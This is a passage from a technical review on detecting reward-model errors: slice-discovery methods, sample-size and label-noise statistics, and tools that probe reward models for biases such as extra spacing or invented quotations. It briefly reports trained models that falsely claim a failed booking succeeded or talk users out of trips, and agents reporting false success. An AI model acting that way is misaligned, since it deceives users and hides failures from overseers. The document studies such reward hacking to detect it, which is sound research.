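The condition behind the robot result is not specific to robots. Many attempts must score low, while a recognisable kind of failure scores much higher. Work on text gives some indirect evidence that this condition matters. Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misranked answer unless it also beats the policy's average. It generally remained a better predictor than ordinary accuracy when they used a different set of prompts or a different reference reward model, and when a GPT model judged the results. However,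 they compared average gains, not harm on a slice.

The robot result seems most likely to recur in AI agents that carry out long tasks. Many of their attempts may fail visibly, but an agent that edits the wrong file and confidently reports success can appear to have succeeded. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

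Ordinary chat differs from the drawer task because most answers are already fluent and on topic. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are correct, 35% are plausible but wrong and 5% are useless, and a reward model gives these groups the same average scores that Robometer gave to successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. The overall average is then about 0.607. Plausible wrong answers score only slightly higher, at 0.61, so weak optimisation would hardly make them more common. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above average. In chat, a bad answer would usually have to outscore good ones before training made it much more common, so a true inversion should matter more there.

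The four-step check would work for text in principle, but it would take more effort. A simulator can record which drawer opened, whereas someone has to read several hundred answers to judge which are subtly wrong. That is still far less work than labelling every answer in a training run, and a developer could repeat the check for each kind of failure they are worried about.

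## How can unknown inverted slices be found in evaluation data and confirmed?

The four-step check works only for failures that someone has thought of in advance. To find an inverted slice that nobody suspects, a developer can take human-labelled pairs, find the ones the reward model ranks wrongly, and search for what those pairs have in common. Researchers have built several methods for this kind of search, called slice discovery, but mostly for classifiers of images, text and tables. No published study appears to have applied any of the methods below to a reward model, and they would need some changes first.

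The search starts with a list of pairs and the reward model's margin on each, r(chosen) − r(rejected). A negative margin means the model ranked the pair wrongly. The pairs should not come from the model's training data, because deep learning models often fit that data almost perfectly, and the few mistakes they make there reveal little about new inputs (*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, 2025).

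### Searching combinations of recorded features

If the dataset records features of each pair, such as topic and language, the obvious approach is to measure the reward model's accuracy for every value and every combination of values. The number of groups grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no features define 40 groups with one condition and another 760 with two.

SliceFinder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches these groups level by level:

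1. Form a group for each single feature value, and compare the model's average loss inside the group with its average loss outside.
2. Report the group if the difference is large relative to the spread of the losses and a statistical test suggests that it isn't luck.
3. Add one more condition to each group that did not qualify, and repeat.

The researchers tested SliceFinder on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The largest group it reported was married people, with 14,065 of the 30,000 records. To see whether it could recover known slices, the researchers also chose groups at random and flipped each label in them with 50% probability. SliceFinder recovered these groups more accurately than ordinary clustering did, in both the census data and a synthetic dataset.

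Swapping half the labels brings accuracy to chance, not below it, so this test did not include an inverted slice. Step 3 could also cause SliceFinder to miss one. Suppose a reward model is right on 60% of coding pairs but on only 30% of those about one old programming language. SliceFinder may report coding as a weak group and then never search its subgroups.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, raise the same objection and rank all groups by a single score instead:

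score = α × (slice error / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (size of dataset / size of slice − 1).

The first term raises the score of groups with high error rates and the second lowers the score of small groups, with α setting the balance. SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring groups above a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger. It doesn't need to check every combination. Adding a condition can only remove examples from a group, so neither the group's size nor its total error can grow. This puts an upper limit on the score of every narrower group, and if that limit is too low, SliceLine skips them all. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, it searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a small cluster. The experiments measured speed and did not test whether SliceLine recovers known slices.

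The choice of α can determine whether SliceLine reports an inverted slice. The earlier reward model has 90% accuracy on most of the data and 20% on a slice with 5% of the pairs, so its error is 13.5% overall and 80% on the slice. With α = 0.5, the slice scores about −7, and SliceLine discards it because the score isn't above zero. With α = 0.95, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, the slice scores 3.7.

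Both methods can find only slices that the recorded features describe. If nobody recorded that some prompts are in Spanish, no combination of topic and length will isolate them.

### Grouping similar examples

Other methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar numbers. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) searches for a region of embedding space where the model's average loss is high. The method starts with a soft-edged sphere around the whole dataset, then moves and shrinks it to raise the weighted average loss inside. A minimum total weight, 5% of the dataset for text, keeps the sphere from shrinking to a few high-loss examples. After finding one region, the method reduces the losses there and searches for another.

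One test ran a sentiment classifier trained on English on 20,000 Amazon reviews. The first region found consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative. The second contained long-winded reviews of novels. In a test on photographs of faces, the regions included profile views and young children. The researchers describe their results for question answering and chest X-rays as more ambiguous. They judged all the regions by inspection and did not plant known slices to check whether the method would recover them.

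Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, combine embeddings with the errors themselves. Domino has three steps:

1. Compute embeddings with a network that places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the phrase "a dog".
2. Fit a mixture model, which assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical position in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions.
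3. Describe each group with the phrase whose embedding best matches the group's average, after subtracting the average for its most common class.

In the second step, the probability that an example belongs to group j is proportional to

P(j) × P(embedding | j) × [P(label | j) × P(prediction | j)]^γ.

When γ is zero, this is ordinary clustering by similarity. A larger γ gives more weight to whether examples share the same kind of error, but may group examples that have nothing else in common.

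Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But when a misleading correlation caused the weakness in photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than simply sorting examples by label and prediction. Such correlations are a likely cause of inverted slices, so this is a serious limitation for finding them.

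The best method missed nearly two thirds of the known slices, so failing to find an inverted slice is weak evidence that a reward model has none. Newer methods may do better. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, describes groups using a concept bottleneck model, which makes its predictions through concepts people can name, but the developer has to train that extra model.

### Spending labels on one suspected group

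Sometimes a developer has noticed a few strange errors and wants to find the group they belong to. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to recognise members of the group with as few human labels as possible. The classifier starts from a few labelled examples and picks the unlabelled example it is least sure about. A person says whether that example belongs to the group, then the classifier retrains and picks another.

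They tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using the dataset's annotations as the person's answers and Llama 3.1's internal representations as embeddings. For comments in the "disagree" group, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. A few hundred labels were also enough for comments about women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary. Simpler classifiers barely improved on some groups defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad", with fewer than 1,000 labels.

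These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common each group is. If 20% of comments belonged to a group, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The evidence is clearer that asking about uncertain examples worked better than asking about random ones.

For a reward model, this method would identify which pairs belong to the group but not whether the model ranks them backwards. It could still save effort, because deciding whether a question is about a child's medication is much easier than deciding which of two answers to it is better. A developer could use the easier labels to find the group and reserve the harder ones for comparing answers inside it.

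### What has to change for reward models

Tests of reward models usually compare groups chosen in advance. *DualEval* reports accuracy for four domains, and *Position* reports it for several types of robot task. Other work, such as *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), generates new answers to look for failures instead of searching existing labels.

A discovery method for reward models has to work with pairs, because a single answer is neither right nor wrong until there is another to compare it with. The choice of embedding determines which slices it can find:

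- Embeddings of the prompt can reveal a topic or a language.
- Embeddings of the answers can reveal a dialect that both answers share.
- The difference between the two answers' embeddings can reveal a contrast, such as only one answer containing a keyword or a list.

The difference changes sign when the answers swap places, so the developer needs a rule for which answer comes first. Putting the chosen answer first causes a problem because it builds the human label into the description of the slice. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the reward model always does. The model is right on 70% of all pairs, but on none of the 300 where the chosen answer is shorter. A search would find this "slice" for any reward model that strongly prefers longer answers.

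Such a slice is informative if someone has checked which answer is correct, as in RM-Bench. If each label is one person's vote, the slice may only reflect disagreement between people, as with the Chatbot Arena pairs described earlier. It is safer to put the answer with the higher reward first in each pair, then look for groups of pairs where people usually chose the other answer. Descriptions of these groups can also be used during training, when reward scores are available but human labels are not.

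The target has to change too. SliceFinder and Spotlight look for high average loss, which is not the same as accuracy below chance. Consider two groups of 100 pairs:

| Group | Ranked correctly | Ranked wrongly | Accuracy | Average Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, each by 1 point | 40, each by 4 points | 60% | 1.80 |
| B | 40, each by 0.2 points | 60, each by 0.2 points | 40% | 0.72 |

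A search by loss ranks group A first, although only group B is inverted by pairwise accuracy. The simplest solution is to count mistakes instead of averaging losses and keep only groups with error rates above 50%. Group A still deserves attention because its large errors could do more damage in training, but the developer should report that finding separately.

Most methods compare a slice with the rest of the data. If a reward model is right 90% of the time elsewhere, a slice with 60% accuracy will look bad even though the model still picks the better answer more often than not. A test for inversion has to compare the slice's accuracy with 50%.

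### How many pairs does it take?

If a is the reward model's true accuracy on the slice, the number of independent pairs needed to distinguish it from 50% is approximately

n = [(0.5z + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))) / (0.5 − a)]².

The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the inversion, and z depends on how strict the test is. For a single test planned in advance with a 5% risk of a false alarm, z is 1.96. A developer who tests 200 candidate slices can divide the 5% by 200 (the Bonferroni correction), which raises z to about 3.66.

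| True accuracy | One planned test | 200 candidate slices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 pairs | 50 pairs |
| 30% | 50 pairs | 120 pairs |
| 40% | 190 pairs | 500 pairs |
| 45% | 780 pairs | 2,000 pairs |

Severe inversions can therefore be confirmed with fairly few labelled pairs, while mild ones require far more than most evaluations have. The domains in *DualEval* contain between 120 and 376 labelled pairs each. The largest has enough for one planned test for an accuracy of 40%, but not for a search through 200 groups inside it. If a slice makes up 5% of the data, a developer would need to draw about 10,000 pairs at random to get 500 from it.

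Small groups will produce many false alarms without a correction for the number of groups examined. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 60% on each of 200 groups, and the dataset has 20 pairs from each. About 11 groups will show an accuracy of 40% or lower by chance. The correction should count every group the search examined, including unreported ones.

A search like SliceFinder's doesn't set in advance how many groups it will test, so Chung and colleagues use a method called alpha-investing. It starts with a budget of false-alarm risk, uses some on each test and regains some with every discovery.

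### Confirming a slice on fresh data

Another solution is to search one part of the data and test the best candidates on the rest. If five candidates survive the search, the correction only has to cover five tests, and confirming an accuracy of 40% takes about 290 fresh pairs per slice instead of 500. All pairs from one prompt should stay in the same part, because otherwise the fresh data will partly repeat the data that suggested the slice.

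The rule for assigning pairs to a slice must not depend on the reward model's mistakes. Domino groups examples using their labels and predictions as well as their embeddings. When γ, the weight on labels and predictions, is large, one group may consist mostly of errors. If the developer applies the same rule to fresh data, it will select errors there too, and the slice will seem confirmed even if its members have nothing else in common. The developer can avoid this by assigning fresh pairs using only their embeddings.

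A better safeguard is to write down what the slice contains and collect new pairs that fit the description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) treats a discovered group as the source of a hypothesis that someone then has to check. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that models that do badly on a discovered group often do not do badly on all the examples that fit its description. A clustering method might collect 60 pairs about tax that the reward model ranks wrongly and leave out 200 that it ranks correctly, in which case "pairs about tax" would be the wrong description of the problem.

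Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, offer a way to decide which candidates are worth testing on fresh data. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and uses artificial ones, called decoys, to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance:

1. Split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, subtract the model's error rate on discovery examples without it from the rate on those with it.
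3. Create decoys by shuffling a property's yes-or-no values among the examples, and calculate the same difference for each.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which chance would account for an estimated 10% or less of the properties that pass.
5. Report a property only if the difference has the same direction in the holdout set and is at least 10 percentage points there.

Suppose 5 of 40 properties and 2 of 200 decoys show a difference of at least 25 points. Since 1% of the decoys pass, about 0.4 of the 40 properties should pass by chance. That is 8% of the five that passed, which is low enough to test all five on the holdout set.

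The researchers tested JANUS on errors by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They had deliberately made some of 160 questions about linked tables require more lookups. The model's error rate was 65% on those and 7.5% on the others, and JANUS confirmed this pattern. It confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, although SliceLine had found groups with error rates of up to 93% in the same data. In a related analysis of one benchmark, a property that passed a decoy test showed a difference of 36 points in the discovery set but only 5 in the holdout set. Choosing the most extreme result may have exaggerated the difference in the discovery set.

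Decoys have no clear advantage over standard methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings, selected the same properties as the decoy method in all three datasets. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still reported at least one property in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 roughly halved JANUS's highest rate.

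Both public benchmarks were small, with 150 and 115 questions, so a failure to confirm a difference there is only weak evidence that none exists. In simulations of this size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It needed a difference of 36 to 47 points to succeed in 80% of simulations, even though half of all the simulated examples had the property. A slice making up 5% of 150 questions would contain only seven or eight.

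JANUS tests whether a slice differs from the rest of the data, not whether its accuracy is below 50%. Decoy slices have roughly the model's overall accuracy, so a slice that stands out from them may be less accurate than average but still above 50%. To confirm an inversion, the developer could use the same holdout set to test whether each slice's accuracy is below 50%, then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results.

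### When the labels are wrong

Even a statistically solid result can be false if the labels on the slice are wrong. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy and ε the share of wrong labels, and suppose the label errors are unrelated to whether the model is right. The earlier formula for swapped training labels then applies to test labels too:

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

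measured accuracy − ½ = (a − ½)(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below one half, the last factor is positive, so label errors pull the measured accuracy toward 50% but can't push it past. If most of the labels are wrong, the factor is negative, and the measured accuracy falls on the opposite side of 50% from the true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Wrong labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 38% |
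| 90% | 20% | 74% |
| 90% | 60% | 42% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

In the third row, a good reward model looks inverted, and in the fourth, wrong labels hide a real inversion. Even the otherwise harmless errors in the first row weaken the effect, so it takes more data to detect. With 20% of labels wrong, a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many pairs.

The identity fails if the label errors are related to the model's errors. Suppose a reward model is right on 60% of pairs, 30% of the labels are wrong, and all the wrong labels fall on pairs the model gets right. The model agrees with only 30% of the labels, so it looks inverted even though most of the labels are correct. This could happen if a confident but false answer fools the annotators but not the model.

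Searching for disagreement between model and labels also tends to find label errors. When d'Eon and colleagues looked at the individual Amazon reviews with the highest loss, almost all had the wrong label, such as a four- or five-star rating on a review that called the CD a waste of money. Spotlight avoided most of these errors by requiring a large region. However, Domino was tested partly on finding slices with unusually many wrong labels, so a discovered group may reflect wrong labels rather than a fault in the model.

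In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for labels that might be wrong in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, they found 15 others with similar prompts and showed them one at a time to a language model as examples. They then measured how much each example changed the probability the model gave to the recorded human choice. An unusually large average change in either direction suggested that the label might conflict with those of similar pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong.

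In the test set of 8,552 pairs, Gemini identified 191 wrong labels. It marked the label as wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of pairs chosen at random. In 142 of the 191, it rated the annotators' choice as the worse answer. A model trained on the original data with direct preference optimisation agreed with Gemini's corrected labels on 69% of those 142 pairs, so it would score only about 31% by the original labels and seem clearly inverted. Correcting the test set raised the model's overall accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.2%, so these errors are as hard to see in the average as an inverted slice.

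More data doesn't solve this problem. The model's accuracy against the recorded labels was 41% on training pairs that Gemini had judged faulty, compared with 71% on a clean sample, even though the model had trained on the faulty pairs' labels. With several thousand faulty pairs, the margin of error is under two points, so a developer who trusted the labels would be certain that the model was inverted on those pairs.

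But Gemini's judgments are not ground truth. When Song and colleagues repeated the test-set audit with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, the three models agreed on only 48% of pairs, and only 38 of the errors were confirmed by all three. Some of the disputed labels may be correct. For example, annotators sometimes preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal, which could be the right choice for someone asked to judge only helpfulness. The disputed pairs also don't form a describable slice, so the study shows that wrong labels can look like an inversion but not how often they dominate a particular topic.

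Before reporting an inversion, a developer should have people relabel a sample of the slice without seeing the original labels or the reward model's scores. The labelers should be the people whose judgment defines the correct ranking, such as doctors for medical advice. Another language model is a weaker substitute because it may share the reward model's biases.

The sample of pairs to recheck has to include some that the reward model appeared to rank correctly. Suppose a slice has 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 40% and 20% random label errors. If the developer rechecks only the 120 apparent mistakes, about 13 will have wrong labels, and correcting them will raise the measured accuracy to about 47%. Rechecking all 200 pairs would give the true accuracy of about 33%, because about 27 of the 80 apparent successes also have wrong labels.

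## How can a reward model be probed for backwards preferences?

A leading reward model tends to score an answer about politics higher when it has three spaces between words instead of one. Searching existing comparisons would probably miss this, because evaluation data rarely contains text spaced this way. To find such preferences, researchers create new answers, usually with a language model, and see how the scores change.

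This kind of audit can show what a reward model prefers. Whether the preference is backwards depends on what people prefer, which most of the methods below don't measure.

### Changing one feature of an answer

A developer can test whether a reward model favours cheerful answers by scoring counterfactual pairs, which are answers that differ only in the feature being tested. Comparing the average scores of cheerful and gloomy answers in a dataset could mislead, because the gloomy ones might also contain more typos. A language model can produce the second answer in a pair by rewriting the first, but it tends to change other features too.

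*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for the unrequested changes a language model makes when it rewrites an answer. The model first removes the feature from the answer and then puts it back. The researchers ignore the original and compare the two rewrites, since both contain such changes.

The method was tested on film reviews. The feature was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect. Typos were added only to reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows the scores for one review after 30% of its words were misspelled.

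| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect on the score. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that it lowers the score by 2 points, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate for the whole dataset became less accurate, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

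Reber and colleagues prove that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the feature's effect under two conditions. The language model's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and the effect of those changes on the score must not depend on the feature. The first condition can easily fail. A language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one, so the two rewrites would differ in content as well as length. A developer can test whether the errors cancel out by making the feature coincide more and more often with something else in the original answers, as in the typo experiment. If they cancel out, the estimate should stay about the same. Another language model can also check whether the two rewrites differ only in the chosen feature.

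Double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of length bias than simple averages did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the bias may be mostly an artefact of poor measurement. Later work suggests this is too optimistic. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting on four newer reward models, which chose the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also found that length bias, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models.

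### Comparing the effect with human choices

RATE measures only the reward model's side of the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues added the human side by showing people the same rewritten pairs.

Two percentages can be enough to show that a reward model has a backwards preference. Suppose the model and people each choose between the same pairs of responses, where only one response in each pair has a given feature. If the model picks the response with the feature in a fraction m of the pairs and people pick it in a fraction h, they must disagree on at least |m − h| of the pairs. For example, if the model picks the jargon-filled version 85% of the time and people pick it 25% of the time, they disagree on at least 60% of the pairs, so the model's accuracy on them is at most 40%.

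Even when the model and the people choose the feature at similar rates, they may be choosing it in different pairs, as happened with flattery in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their choices therefore have to be compared pair by pair to establish agreement.

### Searching for biases with a language model

Rewriting can test only features that someone has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to think of them. They define a bias as a feature that raises the reward on average but makes a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefer the answer less than half the time. Their search works on one topic at a time:

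1. A language model writes many user prompts on the topic, such as requests for agreement with a conspiracy theory.
2. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences.
4. A rewriting model adds each feature to existing answers, changing as little else as possible. The researchers record the average change in reward and how often the judge prefers the new version.
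5. The search keeps the features that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model then proposes four variations on each, and these go back to step 4.
6. After five rounds of testing, the researchers retest the survivors on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

In step 3, the researchers reversed the scores so that the language model would look for faults in answers that had actually scored well. They also didn't mention reward models, to keep the language model from just listing biases it had read about.

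The search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of them clearly raised the reward and clearly lowered the judge's preference. The table shows four of the ten, with ranges across the three rewriting models.

| Topic | Added feature | Average change in reward | Judge preferred the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
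| Political opinions | Three spaces between words | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8% to 18% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11% to 12% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17% to 26% |

The quotations were made up. In one case, the original answer said it couldn't verify whether a video game had gained a new feature, and the rewrite added a fake statement from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature they had written themselves, which was giving specific but false details about an event that never happened. It raised the average reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the answers containing it only 16% of the time. A policy trained on these scores would have an incentive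 to invent details when a user asks about something that doesn't exist.

### Preferences that change with the topic

Wang and colleagues tested the extra spaces on all 20 topics and found that they raised the reward on some and lowered it on others. The average effect was +2.37 for conspiracy beliefs and +1.09 for medical advice, but −2.20 for Python debugging and −3.68 for workplace emails. The 20 results average about +0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect, even though the effect was clearly positive on 11 of them.

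Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.37 points corresponds to a 91% chance that a person would prefer the version with the extra spaces.

Lists are another example. Adding a list changed the score by only 0.02 on average across a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 when users asked how to do an everyday task. That preference is probably not a fault, because people often want numbered steps in a how-to guide.

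### How much does the search miss?

To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model by changing its scores for answers that contained a list, a section heading or an opening such as "Sure". The language model in step 3 could propose the right feature even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the planted effect. It did best when answers with the feature and answers without it were both fairly common in the sample. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test also covered only the proposal step of the search.

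A feature that never appears in the sampled answers is hard to propose directly, but refining earlier proposals can sometimes reach it. The triple spaces began with a typo in a single answer:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
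| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that tested only the initial ideas would have rejected them and might never have tried spacing. Wang and colleagues also compared three searches that each tested 320 features. The search with five rounds did best, followed by those with three rounds and one round. This is weak evidence for refining proposals, because they ran each search once and only six topics produced any results.

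The search also has the weakness that double rewriting was designed to fix, because it compares each original answer with a single rewrite. The researchers did this to save money, since most of the originals lacked the proposed feature. It hardly matters for triple spaces, where a rewrite has little else to change, but it could matter for features like long paragraphs. Adding long paragraphs to ideas for TikTok videos raised the reward by 6.37 points with one rewriting model but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. The researchers therefore required an effect to appear with at least two of the three models, which helps exclude effects caused by one model's unrelated changes but could still miss changes that all three tend to make.

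### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) uses a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, to describe a reward model's preferences as a whole instead of testing them one at a time. Sodhi and colleagues train a language model to write rubrics that lead a separate judge model to make the same choices as the reward model.

In each round, the language model writes several candidate rubrics. The judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and a rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's probabilities match the reward model's, as measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring rubrics more likely, and the next round's instructions include the results of earlier attempts.

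The judge reached about 76% agreement on new pairs for the reward model trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Agreement was only about 64% for rubrics trained on those people's original choices, probably because individual choices are noisier than the reward model's scores.

A sensible rubric with 76% agreement could describe the reward model fairly well and still miss the topic on which the reward model is inverted. Suppose that topic makes up 5% of the pairs, and a judge using the rubric disagrees with the reward model on all of them. Overall agreement would still be 76% if the judge matched the reward model on 80% of the other pairs.

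Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that ARGO's single rubric for a whole domain can be too coarse when the domain mixes, for example, sales reports with legal documents. They suggest adding criteria that depend on the prompt. A developer could also train a separate rubric on each topic, but would first have to choose the topics.

A rubric also doesn't show what causes a high score. If confident answers tend to be detailed, a rubric that rewards confidence may match a reward model that responds only to detail. Some of the agreement may also come from the judge's own preferences instead of the written criteria. This concern grew during training, because the later rubrics for one group dropped most explicit weights and left more to the judge. A criterion from ARGO is best treated as a hypothesis to test with rewritten answers.

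### Explaining individual choices

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine written explanations with rewriting. They train a language model, the explainer, to suggest why the reward model scored one of two answers higher. One explanation might be that the reward model favours answers with step-by-step instructions.

A suggested feature passes if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o. It then trains with direct preference optimisation, using suggestions that passed both tests as "chosen" and an equal number of others as "rejected".

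He and colleagues tested three reward models on 300 new pairs each, with three explanations per pair. They also measured how often another language model could use the explanations to predict which answer the reward model had scored higher. The ranges below cover the three reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three explainers.

| Source of explanations | Passed both tests | Predicted the reward model's choice |
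|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of features | 19% to 23% | 72% to 74% |
| GPT-4o | 35% to 38% | 75% to 79% |
| RewardExplainer, examples only | 25% to 40% | 61% to 80% |
| RewardExplainer, after training on test results | 38% to 48% | 82% to 92% |

Training on the test results helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one of the two tests. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both.

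Requiring both tests removes some of the errors that affect a single rewrite. If the rewriting model improves every answer it touches, the score rises whether the model adds the feature or removes it, so the explanation fails the second test. An edit can still change more than the intended feature. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer confusingly suggests that they have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" raised the score from 0.30 to 3.03. He and colleagues present this as a reward for answering directly, but the edit also added a correct answer.

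To look for biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model, then filtered and grouped the explanations. This produced six candidate biases, including padding, restating the user's situation, overly decisive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Grouping explanations from all prompts together could hide a preference that exists on only one topic. A developer looking for inverted subdomains could sort the explanations by topic first, which they did not try.

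### Generating answers that the reward model misjudges

The methods so far describe a reward model's preferences. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang instead generate individual examples that the reward model scores wrongly, using its own scores as a guide.

One method searches for good answers that the reward model scores low and bad answers that it scores high. The good answers come from a language model trained to give answers of the preferred kind. At each step, the reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of the language model's five most likely next tokens added. The method picks the token that gives the lowest reward, with an adjustment meant to keep the text fluent. The bad answers come from a language model trained on reversed preferences and steered toward high rewards. An attempt succeeds if the new good answer scores below the original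 bad one, or the new bad answer scores above the original good one.

The researchers tested this on 512 examples from each of two datasets about helpfulness and harm, mainly with a reward model built from Mistral 7B. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether each new answer was still harmless or harmful, as intended. The method was better than random edits or edits to a fixed list of features at finding good answers with low scores, but not at finding bad answers with high scores. It found more of these bad answers when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

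Their examples show why a harmlessness check isn't enough to establish a ranking error. When a user asked what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, the reward model gave 0.73 to the dataset's rejected answer, which suggested cat litter and crushed vitamins, and −3.56 to a generated refusal. The refusal is harmless, but it rambles and is full of misspellings. People might dislike it too, in which case the reward model's ranking would be right.

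The method also doesn't identify what the mistakes it finds have in common, as Pathmanathan and Huang point out. A developer would still have to group the mistakes and check whether they form a describable category. Because the method searches for failures, the share of mistakes it finds on a topic can't be used to estimate the reward model's accuracy on that topic.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. The second model stands in for human judgment, so this method can't find mistakes that both models make.

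### Choosing a method

The methods suit different stages of an audit:

| Method | Finds effects limited to one subdomain? | Needs human labels? | Shows causation? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATE | Only if run separately on that subdomain | Not to measure the effect | Yes, if the rewriting errors cancel out | Features nobody thought to test |
| Search by Wang and colleagues | Yes, on the topics it searches | Only for the final check | Mostly, but it relies on single rewrites | Topics not on the list, and faults the judge shares |
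| ARGO | Not with one rubric per domain | None beyond those behind the reward model | No | Exceptions to general preferences |
| RewardExplainer | Possibly, if explanations are sorted by topic | Not to explain choices | Partly, through edits in both directions | Features that don't differ within the sampled pairs |
| Reward-guided generation | It finds single failures, which may not form a slice | Yes, to train the starting language models | No | The reason for a failure |

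If a developer has no particular suspicion, the topic-by-topic search is the best way to start looking for inverted slices. The developer can then check the most promising results with double rewriting, which costs little. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on the rewrites for 25,000 film reviews.

### When does a preference count as an inversion?

A preference found by any of these methods counts as backwards only if people prefer the opposite, and the judge model's judgment is not a reliable substitute for theirs. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually rated answers about conspiracy theories as worse when they advised seeing a mental health professional. Wang and colleagues agreed after checking the results by hand, but a clinician might welcome that advice for a distressed user. Precise statements of uncertainty, which He and colleagues list as a possible bias, are useful if the numbers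 are right.

Automatic checks can also produce many false alarms. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which examined the behaviour of language models rather than reward models, humans confirmed only 19 of 312 automatically identified failures.

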